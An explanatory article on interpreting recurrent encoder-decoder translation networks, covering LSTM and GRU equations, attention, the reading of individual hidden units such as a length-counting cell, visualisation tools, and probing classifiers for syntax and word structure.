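# Interpreting recurrent encoder-decoder networks by reading their activations, ablating their parts, or querying them as black boxes

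## Recurrent encoder-decoders and three ways of studying them

A recurrent encoder-decoder is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a French one. It consists of two recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process sequences one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The encoder condenses the source sentence into a vector, and the decoder produces the translation starting from that vector. This was the standard design for neural machine translation from about 2014 until the transformer replaced it a few years later.

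Training determines what the numbers in the vector represent, but it doesn't label them. Researchers who want to know how a translation was produced have therefore tried reading the numbers, changing them to see how the translation changes, and studying only the network's inputs and outputs.

### From a sentence to a vector and back

The hidden state is the vector that an RNN carries from one step to the next. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, write the update in its general form:

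h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t), with h_0 = 0

Here x_t is the vector for the token at step t, h_(t-1) is the hidden state from the previous step, and f is a function with learned weights. In the simplest RNN, f multiplies each vector by a weight matrix, adds the results, and applies tanh to each number, which maps it to a value between −1 and 1. Each coordinate of the hidden state is called a unit, or neuron, and its value at a given step is its activation.

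Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, joined two such networks and gave the pair its name, though they used it only to score candidate phrases for an older kind of translation system. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, had the network do the whole translation. Their encoder runs to the end of the source sentence, and its last hidden state, v, becomes the starting state of the decoder. The probability of a translation is then a product with one factor per word:

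p(y_1, …, y_T | x) = p(y_1 | v) × p(y_2 | v, y_1) × … × p(y_T | v, y_1, …, y_(T-1))

At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, 80,000 French words in this case. The chosen word becomes the next input, and the process stops when the network produces an end-of-sentence symbol. In practice, a search procedure keeps several partial translations and discards the less probable ones. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches reference translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. An ensemble of five such networks scored 34.8 on an English–French test set, compared with 33.3 for a conventional phrase-based system.

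The vector v has the same length for a sentence of five words as for one of fifty. In the network that Sutskever and colleagues built, it holds 8,000 numbers. Everything about the source that affects the translation has to pass through v. When they reversed the order of the English words and left the French as it was, the score of a single network rose from 25.9 to 30.6. They suspected that the reversal helped training by bringing the first English words close to the first French ones, but said they had no complete explanation.

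### Gates

Plain RNNs are hard to train on long sequences. Training sends an error signal backward through the steps, and the signal tends to vanish or explode on the way. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) addresses this with a second vector, the cell state c_t, and with gates that control what enters it, what stays and what comes out. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give equations equivalent to these, leaving out constant terms:

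| Part | Equation | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate | i = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t-1)) | Sets how much new content each memory cell takes in |
| Forget gate | f = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t-1)) | Sets how much old content stays: near 1 keeps it, near 0 wipes it |
| Output gate | o = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t-1)) | Sets how much of each cell shows in the hidden state |
| New content | g = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t-1)) | Proposes values between −1 and 1 to add |
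| Cell state | c_t = f ⊙ c_(t-1) + i ⊙ g | Combines kept and new content |
| Hidden state | h_t = o ⊙ tanh(c_t) | Passes on what the output gate lets through |

The matrices W and U hold the weights, σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Because the fifth row adds new content to the old, the error signal can travel back through many steps until it meets a forget gate close to 0.

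The original LSTM had no forget gate. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants over 5,400 training runs and found that the forget gate and the final tanh were its most critical parts. The tasks were speech, handwriting and music, not translation. Because each variant was trained from scratch, the results show which parts the design needs in order to learn, but not what a given gate does in a trained network.

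The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues introduced along with the encoder-decoder, has no separate cell state. It computes its hidden state as h_t = (1 − z) ⊙ h_(t-1) + z ⊙ tanh(W x_t + U(r ⊙ h_(t-1))), where the update gate z and the reset gate r have the same form as the LSTM's gates. (The original paper swaps z and 1 − z.) Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs for their experiments because a GRU has only one state to intervene on, while an LSTM has two.

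### Attention

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, found that a GRU encoder-decoder scored 20.99 BLEU on sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.92 on the full test set, while a phrase-based system scored 32.00 and 33.30 on the same sets. They guessed that the network's fixed-length vector lacked the capacity to encode a long, complicated sentence. But they had trained the network only on sentences of up to 30 words, so unfamiliar lengths may account for part of the drop.

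Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, trained on sentences of up to 50 words and still saw quality fall steeply with length. Their remedy was attention, which gives the decoder a fresh summary of the source for every word it produces. One RNN runs over the source from left to right and another from right to left, and the two hidden states at position j, joined end to end, form the encoder state h_j. Before the decoder produces word t, a small network scores each source position against the decoder's previous state s_(t-1):

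e_tj = q · tanh(W s_(t-1) + U h_j)

The vector q and the matrices W and U are further learned weights. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the encoder states takes the place of the single vector v:

α_tj = exp(e_tj) / Σ_k exp(e_tk)

v_t = Σ_j α_tj h_j

For example, if the source has three words and the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the decoder receives 0.7h_1 + 0.2h_2 + 0.1h_3. The encoder no longer has to compress the whole sentence into one vector, because the decoder can use different positions at different steps.

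The score rose from 17.82 to 26.75, and the network with attention showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more. Attention may not account for the whole gain, because the new encoder also ran in both directions and had twice as many units. Sutskever and colleagues reported no trouble with long sentences in a network without attention, but they used a vector eight times as long and reversed the source. So the bottleneck is real, but how much it harms performance depends on the size of the vector and on the training.

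Attention also gave researchers a new set of weights to inspect. When Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights for "European Economic Area", the network put its weight on "Area" while producing "zone", then moved back one word at a time for "économique" and "européenne". The plot can be read as an explanation of the translation, though researchers came to dispute whether it is one.

### After the transformer

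The transformer, introduced in 2017, keeps attention but drops recurrence. It has since replaced recurrent networks in translation and in most of language modelling, the task of predicting the next token of a text. *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026) attributes the shift in language modelling partly to training efficiency, as transformers learn more than LSTMs with the same number of parameters and the same input length.

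Recurrence has returned in state-space models. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, call transformers the current industry standard but point out that their memory use grows with the length of the text and their computation with the square of that length. State-space models avoid this by carrying a state of fixed size. In Mamba-2, which is widely used, the update is h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + γ_t B_t x_t, where α_t is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token, much as a forget gate does. The old state doesn't pass through a tanh, so the model can process a whole sequence in parallel during training. Such layers are now part of large hybrid models that match pure transformers, and Csordás and colleagues studied GRUs partly to help understand these models.

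### Why the hidden state is hard to read

Studying the weights of a trained recurrent encoder-decoder reveals little on its own, because the weights stay the same at every step. A 40-word sentence passes through the same matrices 40 times, so no weight belongs to the subject or the verb, and only the activations differ from one step to the next.

The activations are also hard to interpret. As Karpathy and colleagues note, each output depends on every input up to that point, so the state after "hospital" also reflects the words before it. In a bidirectional encoder, it reflects the words that follow as well. The same word therefore produces different activations in different sentences, and a researcher who sees a unit's activation jump has to work out which word caused it.

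The units also have no labels. Training rewards the network for giving high probability to the right next word, not for making any single unit represent something a person would recognise. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes the relation between units and words as many-to-many, meaning that one unit responds to many words and one word affects many units. Some units are interpretable, such as those in translation networks that track sentence length, but the design does not guarantee this.

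Researchers were reading hidden states before neural networks were used for machine translation. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small RNN with no decoder to predict the next word of artificial sentences. He averaged its 150-number hidden states for each word and found that they clustered into nouns and verbs, with the nouns dividing further into animate and inanimate. A year later, Elman cautioned that the meaningful dimensions of a hidden state do not necessarily line up with its units. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to show that one such direction in a 70-unit network tracked whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural.

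### Three levels of access

What a researcher can learn about a network depends on the access its owner allows. Some researchers can only submit sentences and collect translations. Others can also record the activations while the network runs, and a third group can do both and also overwrite activations during a run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about transformers, similarly distinguishes behavioural evaluation, which examines a model's outputs; descriptive analysis of its internals, which yields correlations; and intervention, which can support causal claims.

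A 40-word sentence from the test set of Bahdanau and colleagues shows the difference. It defines a doctor's "admitting privilege" and ends with "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The network without attention translated the first half correctly but mistranslated the ending as "en fonction de son état de santé", or "based on his state of health". The network with attention translated the ending correctly.

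A researcher with access only to outputs sees that French sentence and perhaps the probability of each word, if the system reveals it. A black-box method varies the input. For example, one could cut the opening clause and see whether the ending is now translated correctly, or replace "doctor" with "nurse" and note which French words change. This shows how the output depends on the input, and it works on any system, including a commercial service whose internals are secret. If the shorter sentence were translated correctly, length would be the likely cause of the original error. But the translations alone could not show whether the encoder had lost the doctor's status or the decoder had failed to use it.

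Reading activations addresses the encoder's side of that question. The network in this example had 1,000 encoder units, so encoding the 40 words produces 40,000 activations, and the decoder produces more. A researcher could plot one unit's activation across the sentence, or train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts a property from the activations. The probe would be trained on the final states of many other sentences, then used to predict whether this one mentions a person's job or their health. A correct prediction would suggest that the information survived the encoding, but it would not show that the decoder uses it.

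Testing whether the network uses a piece of information requires changing its activations. The simplest way is ablation, in which the researcher sets a unit to zero or to its average value, translates the sentence again and compares the two French translations. An interchange intervention is more targeted. The researcher runs the encoder on the same sentence with "nurse" in place of "doctor", copies part of the resulting final state into the original run, and lets the decoder finish. If "médecin" becomes "infirmier" and the rest of the translation stays the same, the copied numbers carry the profession to the decoder. Such experiments link a change in output to a known internal cause, but Barez and colleagues warn that showing an intervention can change a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it.

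Researchers often combine these approaches. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) studied LSTM encoder-decoders with attention. They found a unit whose activation tended to be positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones. They also zeroed groups of units to measure how much the BLEU score fell, and altered activations to control the tense, number and gender of the translation, with varying success.

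## Reading individual hidden units

Researchers hope to find hidden units like the tense unit that Bau and colleagues described, where a single number has a meaning that a person can put into words. The most direct way to look for one is to record a unit's activation at every step and compare it with the text. When this works, it yields a claim that anyone can check on new sentences. For example, a unit that counts words should change by about the same amount at every word. Unlike probing, this method needs no second model, and it can reveal a mechanism that no one thought to look for.

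### Colouring text by the value of a cell

Karpathy and colleagues looked for such units in LSTMs trained to predict the next character of a text. These networks are language models, not encoder-decoders, though their cells follow the same equations. The texts were *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and source code from the Linux kernel (6.2 million characters). To inspect a cell, the team printed a passage and coloured each character by tanh(c), where c is the cell's value at that step, with red for −1 and blue for +1.

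Several cells produced patterns that are easy to name. One started each line at a high value and declined gradually until the next line break, so its value indicated the position within the line. Another turned on inside quotation marks and off outside them. In code, some cells were active inside comments or strings, one was active inside the parentheses after "if", and one had an activation that increased with indentation depth.

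The quotation cell is the most striking of these because it held its value for so long. During training, the error signal travelled back at most 100 characters, so the network was never directly trained to link quotation marks further apart than that. Yet the cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on short passages and then generalise to longer ones. This would be expected if the cell works as a switch, because with its forget gate near 1 and its input gate near 0, it keeps its value whether the closing mark comes after 50 steps or 230. A cell fitted to the typical length of a quotation would have switched off too early.

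The team also measured how often each cell's gates were left-saturated (below 0.1) or right-saturated (above 0.9) over the test text. Some forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, which makes their cells close to pure accumulators that keep what they hold and add to it. No forget gate was left-saturated all the time, so no cell worked from the current input alone. No output gate stayed open or shut throughout. In the first layer, most gates were between the two thresholds, and the team could not explain why.

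However, a threshold of 0.9 is loose for claims about long memory. Without input, a cell whose forget gate stays at 0.9 loses about half its value in seven steps. After 230 steps, a cell keeps about a tenth of its value if the gate stays at 0.99, and about four fifths if it stays at 0.999. The quotation cell therefore needs either a forget gate very close to 1 or regular additions through the input gate, and the saturation figures don't show which cells have either.

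Karpathy and colleagues also compared the predictions of their best LSTM with those of a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it. The LSTM was clearly better at predicting line breaks, which come about every 70 characters in the *War and Peace* file, and the brackets and spacing that structure code. On closing braces, it was only slightly better when the opening brace lay within 20 characters. Its advantage grew for braces up to about 60 characters apart and then slowly shrank. So the network uses information from well beyond 20 characters back, of the kind that the line-length cell carries, but the comparison doesn't show whether the information reaches the output through that particular cell.

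### A network that counts letters

Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016), in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, give the clearest example from an encoder-decoder. They set out to explain why their translation network's output consistently had almost the same total length as human translations of the same text, although nothing in the network's design measures length. Older statistical systems kept track of which source words they had already translated, but their builders still had to tune a length bonus because the systems otherwise tended to produce translations that were too short.

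To see how a network could do this, Shi and colleagues trained an LSTM encoder-decoder with only four units to copy strings of the letters a and b. It learned from 2,500 random strings of up to nine letters. The encoder's final cell state was four numbers, so they could plot all of them for many strings and see what each one tracked. The last column below applies their description to the string "a b a b b b".

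| Unit | What its value tracks | Approximate value for "a b a b b b" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length, as a negative number | −6 |
| 2 | Number of b's minus number of a's, plus 1 if the string ends in a | 2 |
| 3 | Number of a's at the start; below 1 if the string starts with b | 1 |
| 4 | Positive only if the string is all b's, apart from a possible final a; otherwise a mixture of length and the balance of b's | Not positive |

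Shi and colleagues interpret unit 1 as controlling the output length. Like Sutskever and colleagues, they fed the source in backwards, so the encoder receives b b b a b a. Each letter, whether a or b, lowers unit 1 by about 1. The decoder starts from the value the encoder ended on, and each letter it writes raises the unit by about 1. The round numbers here come from Shi and colleagues' rule of about 1 per letter, because they display the activations as colours.

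| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter read by the encoder | b | b | b | a | b | a |
| Unit 1 afterwards | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| Letter written by the decoder | a | b | a | b | b | b |
| Unit 1 afterwards | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

When unit 1 returns to zero, the probability of the end-of-string symbol rises sharply and the network stops. The LSTM equations suggest why the change is so abrupt. The cell value passes through tanh before reaching the output layer, and tanh is almost flat away from zero. It equals −0.9999 at −5, −0.96 at −2, −0.76 at −1 and 0 at 0. If the output gate stays steady, the count moves evenly inside the cell, but the value that reaches the output layer barely changes until the last two letters.

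This reading also explains the network's mistakes. On new strings of up to 14 letters, it occasionally wrote an a for a b or the reverse, but it always got the length right, as we would expect if one unit holds the length and the others hold the content. On much longer strings, the length could also be slightly off. For example, given 28 b's, the network wrote 27. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the steps not being exactly 1.

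An error of only 3% per letter can make the output too short on long strings while leaving short ones correct. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each letter read lowers unit 1 by 0.97, each letter written raises it by exactly 1, and the network stops when the unit is as close to zero as it will get. After reading 28 letters, the unit is at −27.16. Writing 27 letters brings it to −0.16 and a 28th would bring it to 0.84, so the network stops one letter short. After reading 14 letters, the unit is at −13.58. Writing 13 letters brings it to −0.58 and a 14th brings it to 0.42, which is closer to zero, so the network writes the correct number.

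This reading explains more than most readings of a hidden unit do, but Shi and colleagues did not test it by changing unit 1. If the reading is right, raising the unit's value by 2 before decoding should make the copy two letters shorter.

### Length in an English–French system

The same team then trained a full-size translator on 12 million English–French sentence pairs. It had two layers of 1,000 LSTM units each, too many to inspect one by one. So they ran test sentences through the encoder and, at each of 143,379 tokens, recorded the cell values together with the number of tokens read so far. They then used least squares to find the weights that best predict this number, L, from the cell values:

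predicted L = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + … + w_1000 c_1000

R-squared measures the fit. It is 1 minus the squared prediction error divided by the total squared variation in L, so it equals 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than always guessing the average of L.

| Units used to predict length | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.981 |
| The ten that do best individually | 0.868 | 0.947 |
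| Ten chosen to work well together (beam search) | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| Units 109 and 334 | | 0.936 |
| Unit 109 alone | | 0.894 |

A single unit out of a thousand thus carries most of the information about length. If the token counts have a standard deviation of ten, an R-squared of 0.990 corresponds to a typical error of one token and 0.894 to an error of about three. Unit 109 alone is too imprecise to explain why the translations come out at the right length. Ranking units one at a time can also mislead. In the first layer, the ten best individual units predict length less well together than ten units chosen jointly, presumably because the individually best units largely duplicate one another.

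Shi and colleagues plotted decoder units 109 and 334 on a sample sentence, where the two behaved similarly but not identically. The probability of ending the sentence jumped from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ and then to 0.998. The decoder can't determine when to stop by counting alone, because a French translation may differ in length from its English source, depending on which words the decoder has chosen. The researchers concluded that the two units contribute by degrees to the decision to stop, rather than acting as a simple switch.

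The measurements do not fully support that last claim. The study correlates the units with length but does not remove them, so it does not show what would happen to the translations without unit 109. Any value that drifts steadily as the encoder reads will correlate with the number of words read, whether or not the decoder uses it. The R-squared figures also all come from the encoder, while the question is when the decoder stops. For the decoder, the paper shows only one example sentence.

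Counting also appears in other networks. In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM with 100 units to read 300 tokens and then name the middle one. This network is not an encoder-decoder, since it produces a single token, but the task requires detecting when the middle has been reached. Using the same regression, they found that the whole cell state predicted the position with an R-squared of 0.998, and that the best two units individually reached 0.919 and 0.901. On a sample input, both units rose linearly until the middle token and then dropped to nearly zero, when the network no longer needed a count. Steady drift would not produce that drop, so this is better evidence of a working counter than a high correlation alone, though Liu and colleagues did not remove the units either.

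### Collecting the phrases that activate a unit

A coloured passage shows what a unit does in one place. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, went through a whole collection of text instead and listed the phrases on which each unit was most active. They called the method top-k contexts:

1. Run every sentence through the network, token by token.
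2. Store the activations in a table M, where M_it is the activation of unit i at token t.
3. Sort each row by activation and keep the k highest entries, along with the words leading up to each.

Their network had two GRUs that read the same image captions and did not translate them. One, called Visual, used the whole caption to predict a vector describing the picture. The other, called Textual, was a language model.

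Many of the lists had an obvious theme. For one unit in Visual, all of the top 20 three-word contexts were about home electronics, such as "cables on it" and "camera parts and". A unit in Textual responded to a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving", which combines a topic with a grammatical pattern. Other units depended on earlier words. One was modestly active on "broccoli", fell during "on a", rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". All of its top five-word contexts named more than one food, so it seems to respond to a food that accompanies another, a pattern that a list of single words would not show.

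The method assumes that high activations are the important ones. A unit may behave quite differently at lower activations, which the lists leave out. Kádár and colleagues also point out that the results are harder to interpret for networks that read backwards. This matters for translation because the encoder Bahdanau and colleagues introduced with attention reads in both directions.

To find out which words matter to the network as a whole, they devised a second measure, the omission score. It compares the final hidden state for a sentence S with the final state for the same sentence without word i:

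omission(i, S) = 1 − cosine(h_end(S), h_end(S without word i))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a score near 0 means that deleting the word hardly changed the direction of the state. For "the black dog is running", the score of "black" is the distance between that sentence's state and the state for "the dog is running". In one caption, "pizza" had the highest score in Visual. Deleting it changed the closest matching photograph from one of a pizza on a plate to one of a table with salad-like dishes.

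In Visual, nouns scored highest, followed by adjectives and then verbs, while grammatical words like "the" and "of" scored low. Scores in Textual were more even, and grammatical words counted for relatively more. The identity of the word explained 48% of the variation in Visual's scores and 38% in Textual's. Visual gave extra weight to words at the start of the caption, probably because captions tend to open with the main object in the picture, while Textual gave more weight to words towards the end. The same noun could also score high as the subject of a sentence and low as the second half of a pair joined by "and", so the network was responding to more than the identity of the word.

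The omission score applies to any network that condenses a sentence into one vector, including an encoder without attention. It measures how far the whole state moved, so it does not isolate any one unit or show whether the output depended on the movement. For the pizza caption, the change in the retrieved photograph shows that the output did depend on it.

### Tools for browsing activations

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents an interactive program based on the idea that a group of units may switch on for a whole phrase. The user highlights a phrase and sets a threshold, and the program finds every unit whose activation stays above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can also require that the units be below it just before or after the phrase. The program then searches the data for other passages that switch on as many of the same units as possible and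 displays the best 50.

The matches offer a quick way to test a hunch. In a language model with 650 units per layer, selecting the phrase "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, which began with different words and varied in length. A selection starting with "has invited" returned mostly verb phrases. The network had been trained only to predict the next word, without grammatical labels.

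RNNVis, the program that *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* introduced a year later, averages over many occurrences of a word instead of relying on one passage. For each unit i and word w, it computes the expected response, which is the average change in the unit when the network reads that word:

response_i(w) = average of (h_t,i − h_(t-1),i) over all steps t at which the input is w

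For LSTMs, the program uses the cell state instead of h. The user sees which words most increase or decrease a unit's value. The program also clusters units and words, and shows each cluster of units next to the cluster of words it responds to. This suits networks in which many units share a function.

One of its test cases was a GRU with 50 units that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The display showed one group of units tied to positive words and another tied to negative words, but it left out strong negative words such as "worst" and "bad", even though they occurred in the reviews. An expert suspected that the network handled negative reviews less well, checked the training data and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the expert balanced the data and retrained the network, test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9% and the missing words appeared.

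Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018) built *Seq2Seq-Vis* for encoder-decoders with attention. It follows a sentence through five stages of translation: encoding, decoding, attention, prediction of the next word, and the search that picks the final output. For any encoder or decoder state, it finds the 20 most similar states from 50,000 training sentences and shows the sentences they came from.

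Their main example is a German sentence meaning "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets." The system produced "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", with nothing for "dunkel", the German for "dark". The user checks each stage in turn:

1. **Encoder.** The states most similar to the one for "dunkel" come mostly from other uses of that word or its variants, so the encoder seems to have registered it.
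2. **Decoder.** The states around "gets" resemble training states that led to "dark", "darker" or "darkness", so the decoder was in a suitable position to produce the word.
3. **Attention.** After "gets", the attention weight on "dunkel" is very high.
4. **Prediction.** "To" is slightly more probable than "dark", but the two are close.
5. **Search.** The program had kept too few partial translations, and none of them contained "dark".

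The user then clicks on "dark" to force the choice, and the rest of the translation comes out correctly. This supports the diagnosis, because the error went away when the user changed its suspected cause. However, the user changed an output word rather than a hidden unit, and the only evidence for ruling out the encoder and decoder is resemblances between states.

### Hand-picked examples

The main objection to reading individual units is that people choose the examples by eye, and most units have no clear interpretation. Karpathy and colleagues show several readable cells, but Karpathy estimates that only about 5% of the cells in such networks do something a person can interpret. A network with thousands of units and a long text gives people many chances to find a pattern that looks meaningful over a few lines. It is also easier to name a unit than to rule out other interpretations. The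 line-length cell might respond to something else that changes steadily along a line, and a single coloured passage would look the same in either case.

Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from the people who built the tools. With LSTMVis, Strobelt and colleagues found that single units in text data were rarely interpretable, "with a few exceptions (quotes, brackets, and commas)". They had more success with an LSTM trained on the chords of rock and pop songs, where one unit switched on at the start of a standard progression and off when it resolved. Whether units are readable may therefore depend on how regular the data are, and translation data are far less regular than chord progressions or source code. Strobelt and colleagues later tried charts of individual hidden-state values in Seq2Seq-Vis, but the experts they worked with rejected the charts as too noisy. *Visualizing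 RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings* (2019) calls it "dubious" that raw activation values tell a person much about how information flows through a network, and instead proposes training a classifier to translate a whole state into the words it predicts.

One reply is to score units numerically instead of judging them by eye. Shi and colleagues computed how well units predict length over 143,379 tokens, and with that many observations an R-squared of 0.894 cannot be a coincidence, even for the best of 1,000 units. The same approach can extend to grammar. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) reports units that track whether a noun is singular or plural. However, researchers have to decide beforehand what to look for, which gives up some of the openness that made reading units attractive. In practice, they can form a guess by looking at the units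 and then test it with a score.

Strobelt and colleagues did this for the phrases in LSTMVis. For every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled set, they recorded which units stayed on throughout, then used principal component analysis to plot the patterns in two dimensions. The noun phrases separated from the verb phrases, so the matches they had seen on screen were not lucky picks. However, this result concerns patterns across many units and doesn't show that any single unit has a meaning of its own.

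Kádár and colleagues went furthest towards including every unit. They divided each unit's activations into 20 equally filled bins and computed the mutual information between the bin, a, and the context, c:

I(A; C) = Σ p(a, c) log [p(a, c) / (p(a) p(c))]

This is zero when the activation carries no information about the context, and it grows as the two become more closely linked. The contexts were runs of one to three words or of one to three grammatical labels, such as "subject" or "object". For each type of context, they took the median over all the units in each network and divided Textual's median by Visual's. The ratio was higher for grammatical labels than for words, and the two sets of results did not overlap when they resampled the data 5,000 times. Units in the language model were thus more closely tied to grammar, relative to those in the image network, as the hand-picked phrases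 had suggested. The medians include units that are hard to interpret, but they only compare the two networks and don't show how many units a person could label.

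## Predicting linguistic properties from the hidden state

Most single units have no clear meaning, but many units together can still encode a property reliably. Shi and colleagues, for example, predicted sentence length more accurately from all 1,000 cells of a layer than from the best single cell. Many researchers therefore train a probe, also called a diagnostic classifier, on the whole hidden state. Training finds a weighted combination of units that predicts a property such as tense. A readable unit is the special case in which one unit gets all the weight.

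### Training a probe

The procedure is much the same in every study:

1. Train a translator on pairs of sentences, then freeze its weights.
2. Run new sentences through the encoder and store the hidden state at each word, or the final state if the property belongs to the whole sentence.
3. Label each word or sentence with the property, using human annotation or an automatic tagger.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the stored vector alone.
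5. Test it on other sentences and compare its accuracy with simple baselines.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes p(label | h) = softmax(A h + b), where h is the hidden state and the matrix A and vector b are learned. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds a hidden layer, computing softmax(W_2 max(0, W_1 h)), and can detect properties that depend on combinations of units.

The baselines matter because many labels are easy to guess. "Dog" is nearly always a singular noun, so a table of each word's most frequent tag gets most parts of speech right. Such a table scored 89.9% on the English data used in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018). Only accuracy above that level suggests that the encoder has used the context.

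### Syntax in the encoder of a translator

In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) tested whether an LSTM translator learns English grammar when trained only on strings of words. They compared encoders from English–French and English–German translators with the encoder of an autoencoder, a network trained to copy its English input. They predicted a sentence's voice (active or passive), tense and top-level structure from the encoder's state for the whole sentence. They predicted each word's part of speech and the smallest phrase containing it from the state at that word.

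The contrast is clearest for voice. Always guessing "active" was right 82.8% of the time. A linear probe reached 92.8% on the English–French encoder but only 82.7% on the autoencoder. Translating a passive sentence requires choosing a French verb form, while copying it requires only its words in order. Since both encoders were tested with the same kind of probe, the ten-point gap must come from what the encoders learned.

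The team also froze each encoder and trained a new decoder to write the sentence's parse tree as a string of brackets and labels. The new decoder could produce full parses from the translators' states, whereas the autoencoder had largely memorised its sentences. The parse-tree decoder is itself a large network and could supply some of the grammar, so the comparison between encoders is better evidence than the quality of any one tree.

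### Word structure

Words also express grammar through endings and prefixes that mark number, tense or gender. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, probed two-layer LSTM encoder-decoders with attention, trained on transcripts of TED talks. Some encoders received one learned vector per word, while others built each word's vector from its letters. The probe, an MLP with a hidden layer as large as the encoder state (typically 500 units), predicted the parts of speech that automatic taggers had assigned.

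| Translation | Probe accuracy, word input | Probe accuracy, letter input | BLEU, word / letter input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–English | 89.62 | 95.35 | 24.7 / 28.4 |
| Arabic–Hebrew | 88.33 | 94.66 | 9.9 / 10.7 |
| German–English | 93.54 | 94.63 | 29.6 / 30.4 |
| French–English | 94.61 | 95.55 | 37.8 / 38.8 |
| Czech–English | 75.71 | 79.10 | 23.2 / 25.4 |

Letter input helped most with rare words. On hand-annotated Arabic, the Arabic–Hebrew encoder gained 14.3 percentage points overall and 37.6 on words missing from the training data. The errors suggest that letter input made it easier to detect the definite article, which Arabic writes as the prefix "Al-". With word input, the probe often mistook a noun with the article for one without it, but with letter input this mistake almost disappeared.

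Without attention, probe accuracy also fell from 89.62% to 74.10% on the Arabic–English encoder, but only from 86.71% to 85.54% on the English–Arabic decoder. This is likely because a decoder without attention receives only the encoder's final state, so training does little to make the encoder's state at each word represent that word. The decoder's states held much more information about the word just read than about the next word, whose tag the probe predicted with 36% to 54% accuracy, depending on the language pair.

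Belinkov and colleagues then compared layers and found that the first usually gave more accurate tags than the second, although adding the second layer improved translation. They suggested that lower layers mainly encode word structure and higher ones meaning. Zhang and Bowman found the same ordering in untrained LSTMs with random weights. The last row below comes from their study, which used English and a different tag set, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

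| Encoder (word input) | Word vectors | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| French–English | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Czech–English | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |
| Untrained, English | 90.2 | 93.7 | 90.5 |

The untrained network shows the largest drop between the layers, even though it has learned nothing about word structure or meaning. The architecture alone could therefore produce the pattern that Belinkov and colleagues attributed to a division of labour.

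Higher layers seem to benefit from training on tasks that involve sentence structure. *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (2018) reports that deeper layers predicted the larger phrases around a word better than shallow ones did. Zhang and Bowman used supertags, detailed labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. In an untrained network, the second layer was worse than the first at predicting them (83.5% against 85.4%), but in a translation model with attention, trained on five million sentence pairs, it was slightly better (92.2% against 91.6%).

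### The effect of the target language

Belinkov and colleagues found that encoders captured source word forms less well when the target language had rich word forms, contrary to what one might expect. With the same Arabic sentences as input, the encoder gave the best tags when the target was English, followed by German and then Hebrew. A German encoder scored 93.5% with English as the target, 92.7% with Arabic, and 89.3% when it only copied German. The copying networks reproduced their input almost perfectly, so good output does not guarantee that the encoder represents grammar well.

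Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, questioned this ranking, noting that the differences were small, possibly not significant, and that a single tag mixes several properties. They trained LSTM translators from French into Italian, German and English on identical French sentences, then probed for number, tense and gender separately. The target language had a large effect only on gender. Gender probes did best when the target was Italian, where a noun often has the same gender as in French, and worst when it was English, which barely marks gender. German came in between.

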